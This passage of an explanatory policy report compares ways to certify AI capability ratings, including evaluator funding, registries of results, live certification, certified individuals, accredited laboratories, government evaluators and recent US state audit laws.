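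Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Drug companies already pay fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the rating it wanted could go to another agency.

New state laws do not go this far. California's SB 813 lets evaluators accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a similar rule in the Illinois bill before it became law. Such rules bar companies from paying for a good result, but an evaluator may still hope that one will bring more work.

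### Publishing and ending a level

A developer that could repeat a test and publish only its best result would have a good chance of getting a level it did not deserve. For example, a payroll system with a true success rate of 78% has only about a 3% chance of passing 86 of 100 tasks in one attempt, but about a 27% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts with new tasks. The assessor should therefore register each test before it begins and publish every result.

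Raji and colleagues recommend a registry of all audit results, at least in summary form, so that companies cannot hide bad ones. An entry for an AI capability level should give the level, the version, the setup, the number of tasks and the interval. The assessor would have to keep current tasks secret but could publish retired ones.

A three-year expiry date would be too long for AI capability ratings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Automated checks can compare a product's answers with a stored "fingerprint" of the model, which would help catch changes the developer does not announce.

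Retesting would have to be much cheaper than a full audit. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is too much to spend after every monthly update. An assessor could instead run a new sample of tasks automatically after each update and investigate further only if the score changed.

### The case for certified individuals

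The UK government is trying to create a profession before it accredits firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy:

- certifying or registering the people who do the checking
- certifying the processes they use
- accrediting the firms they work for

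It chose to start with people because the field was too young for process certification or accreditation. Certifying a process might imply that experts agreed on the best method when they did not, and could discourage firms from improving it. Accreditation needs technical standards, and few existed. A well-trained person can change methods as knowledge in the field grows.

A consortium is now preparing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* explains. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for information technology, leads the work on the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The government suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify because it was relatively mature. But its plan excluded certifying AI products, so the new profession would not necessarily award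 capability levels.

Certifying individuals also makes someone personally responsible for each rating. A lead appraiser who inflates one may lose their career, whereas a large firm may lose only one client. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that the results of financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

The main objection is that one person cannot do the job. A lead appraiser needs a rulebook and a good team, but an AI assessor also needs computing power, a secure bank of tasks and experts in whatever the system does. Kalkar and colleagues list adversarial testing, data analysis, interviewing and knowledge of the field among the skills an evaluation team needs. A certified leader could hire specialists, as lead appraisers do for high maturity appraisals, but would still need an organization to look after the task bank.

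Compulsory licenses also have an uncertain effect on quality. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence from accountants, dentists and teachers, and substantial evidence that licensing reduces the number of people who can offer a service. A voluntary certificate would carry less of that risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose certification of evaluators as one condition for approving the organization they work for, but note that the criteria and institutions for certifying them don't exist yet.

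### The case for accredited laboratories

A laboratory can own the task bank, test every system under the same conditions, and keep its records when staff leave. An accreditation body can also limit a laboratory to the tests it does well. For example, Kalkar and colleagues say that an evaluator of AI classroom tutors should not automatically be allowed to assess hacking ability.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organization to government licenses. Demand for AI audits will probably grow quickly, and licenses could restrict supply. Government agencies lack the staff to inspect everything themselves. Accreditation also leaves room for a regulator to supervise the auditors later, as happened in US financial auditing after the Enron scandal.

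Brundage and colleagues also model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on that regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials, much as the CMMI Institute does, but it would get most of its power from government and would not sell the standard. They also propose an accreditation program with a basic tier and specialties such as capability evaluation and biosecurity. Some co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from these proposals but would also be supervised much more strictly.

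US states have begun to approve or require outside evaluators, though not to award capability levels.

| State | What the law does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813) | Lets evaluators apply for official designation, but requires no developer to use them | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California (AB 1405) | Sets up a public registry for AI auditors | Due by January 1, 2029 |
| Connecticut (HB 5222) | Starts a pilot with up to five approved evaluators | Passed in May 2026 |
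| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year | From January 1, 2028 |

The laws differ in how much they require of auditors. CalMatters describes the California registry as "allowing" auditors to register, while Kalkar and colleagues describe registration as compulsory. In Illinois, the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Because an Illinois audit examines what the company does, it will resemble a CMMI appraisal more than a capability test.

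A shortage of experts could delay any of these plans. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialized organizations that evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. But rating capability at the frontier might not require many experts. If ten developers each released six versions a year that needed a level, and each rating took five people six weeks, the ratings would take 1,800 weeks of work a year, or about 40 full-time staff. A few large laboratories could manage this, though they would compete for staff with developers and with evaluators who study other risks. Demand would be far greater if every business that adapted an AI system needed its own rating.

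Experts may also be too close to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and would let its recent employees help only with narrow technical questions. They also want to train academic researchers, which could add people to the pool who have never worked for a developer. These measures would reduce financial conflicts more than intellectual ones. Blind proficiency tests could help with both, because they would reveal assessors who consistently rated too high or too low, whatever the reason.

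### The case for government evaluators

A government can require developers to provide access, pay its staff without charging developers, and handle weapons secrets that a private laboratory should not have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already runs something close to a capability rating for face recognition systems. Companies run their models through a special software interface, so NIST can compare them on the same test without seeing their designs.

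But Raji and colleagues report that NIST's test, though precise, did not measure differences between demographic groups for years. When NIST measured them in 2019, after outside researchers had exposed the problem, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people. A government laboratory therefore benefits from outsiders who can run different tests.

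Government capacity varies widely. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while its US counterpart had far less. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps and changing political priorities as reasons to consider an oversight body outside government. The Defense Department's suspension of its cybersecurity assessments shows how suddenly political priorities can change. A government might also favor its own country's developers, so foreign buyers might not trust its ratings. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove an oversight body's board members.

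Secrecy is harder to avoid when governments do the testing. They publish little about their evaluations, although the UK institute publishes more than most. Private laboratories must also keep some things secret, to protect their tasks and the developers' information. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full record to the developer and the oversight body, and publish a standard statement of what the evaluators tested, the result and its limits. If a developer withheld necessary information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence for a conclusion. The public would still have to trust someone, but a second laboratory with the same access could check the result.

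### Levels that nobody has defined

Certified individuals, accredited laboratories and government evaluators would all need an agreed scale, and no such scale exists. They could report today that a system passed 84% of a certain set of tasks with certain tools, but they couldn't say with authority that this made the system "Expert".

The 1987 thresholds behind CMMI's levels were arbitrary, but buyers still found the levels useful because everyone used the same ones. AI levels with arbitrary thresholds could also be useful as a shared convention. The Defense Department could make its contractors adopt the CMMI levels, but no single buyer has that much influence over AI developers, because they sell to so many kinds of customer.

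If a scale became popular, developers would also train their systems for its tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals of an audit stable while changing the methods often. For a capability level, this would mean replacing tasks regularly and checking that the new ones were as hard as the old, so that a system couldn't rise a level because the test had become easier.

Narrow levels, such as one for payroll, would be easier to define than general ones. Payroll firms could agree on a set of common tasks, have a laboratory test systems on them, and compare the scores with how well the systems later performed at work. If systems that passed made fewer mistakes in real payrolls, buyers would have a reason to use the level. A general level would require deciding how much payroll should count relative to medicine or law, which assessor training can't settle.
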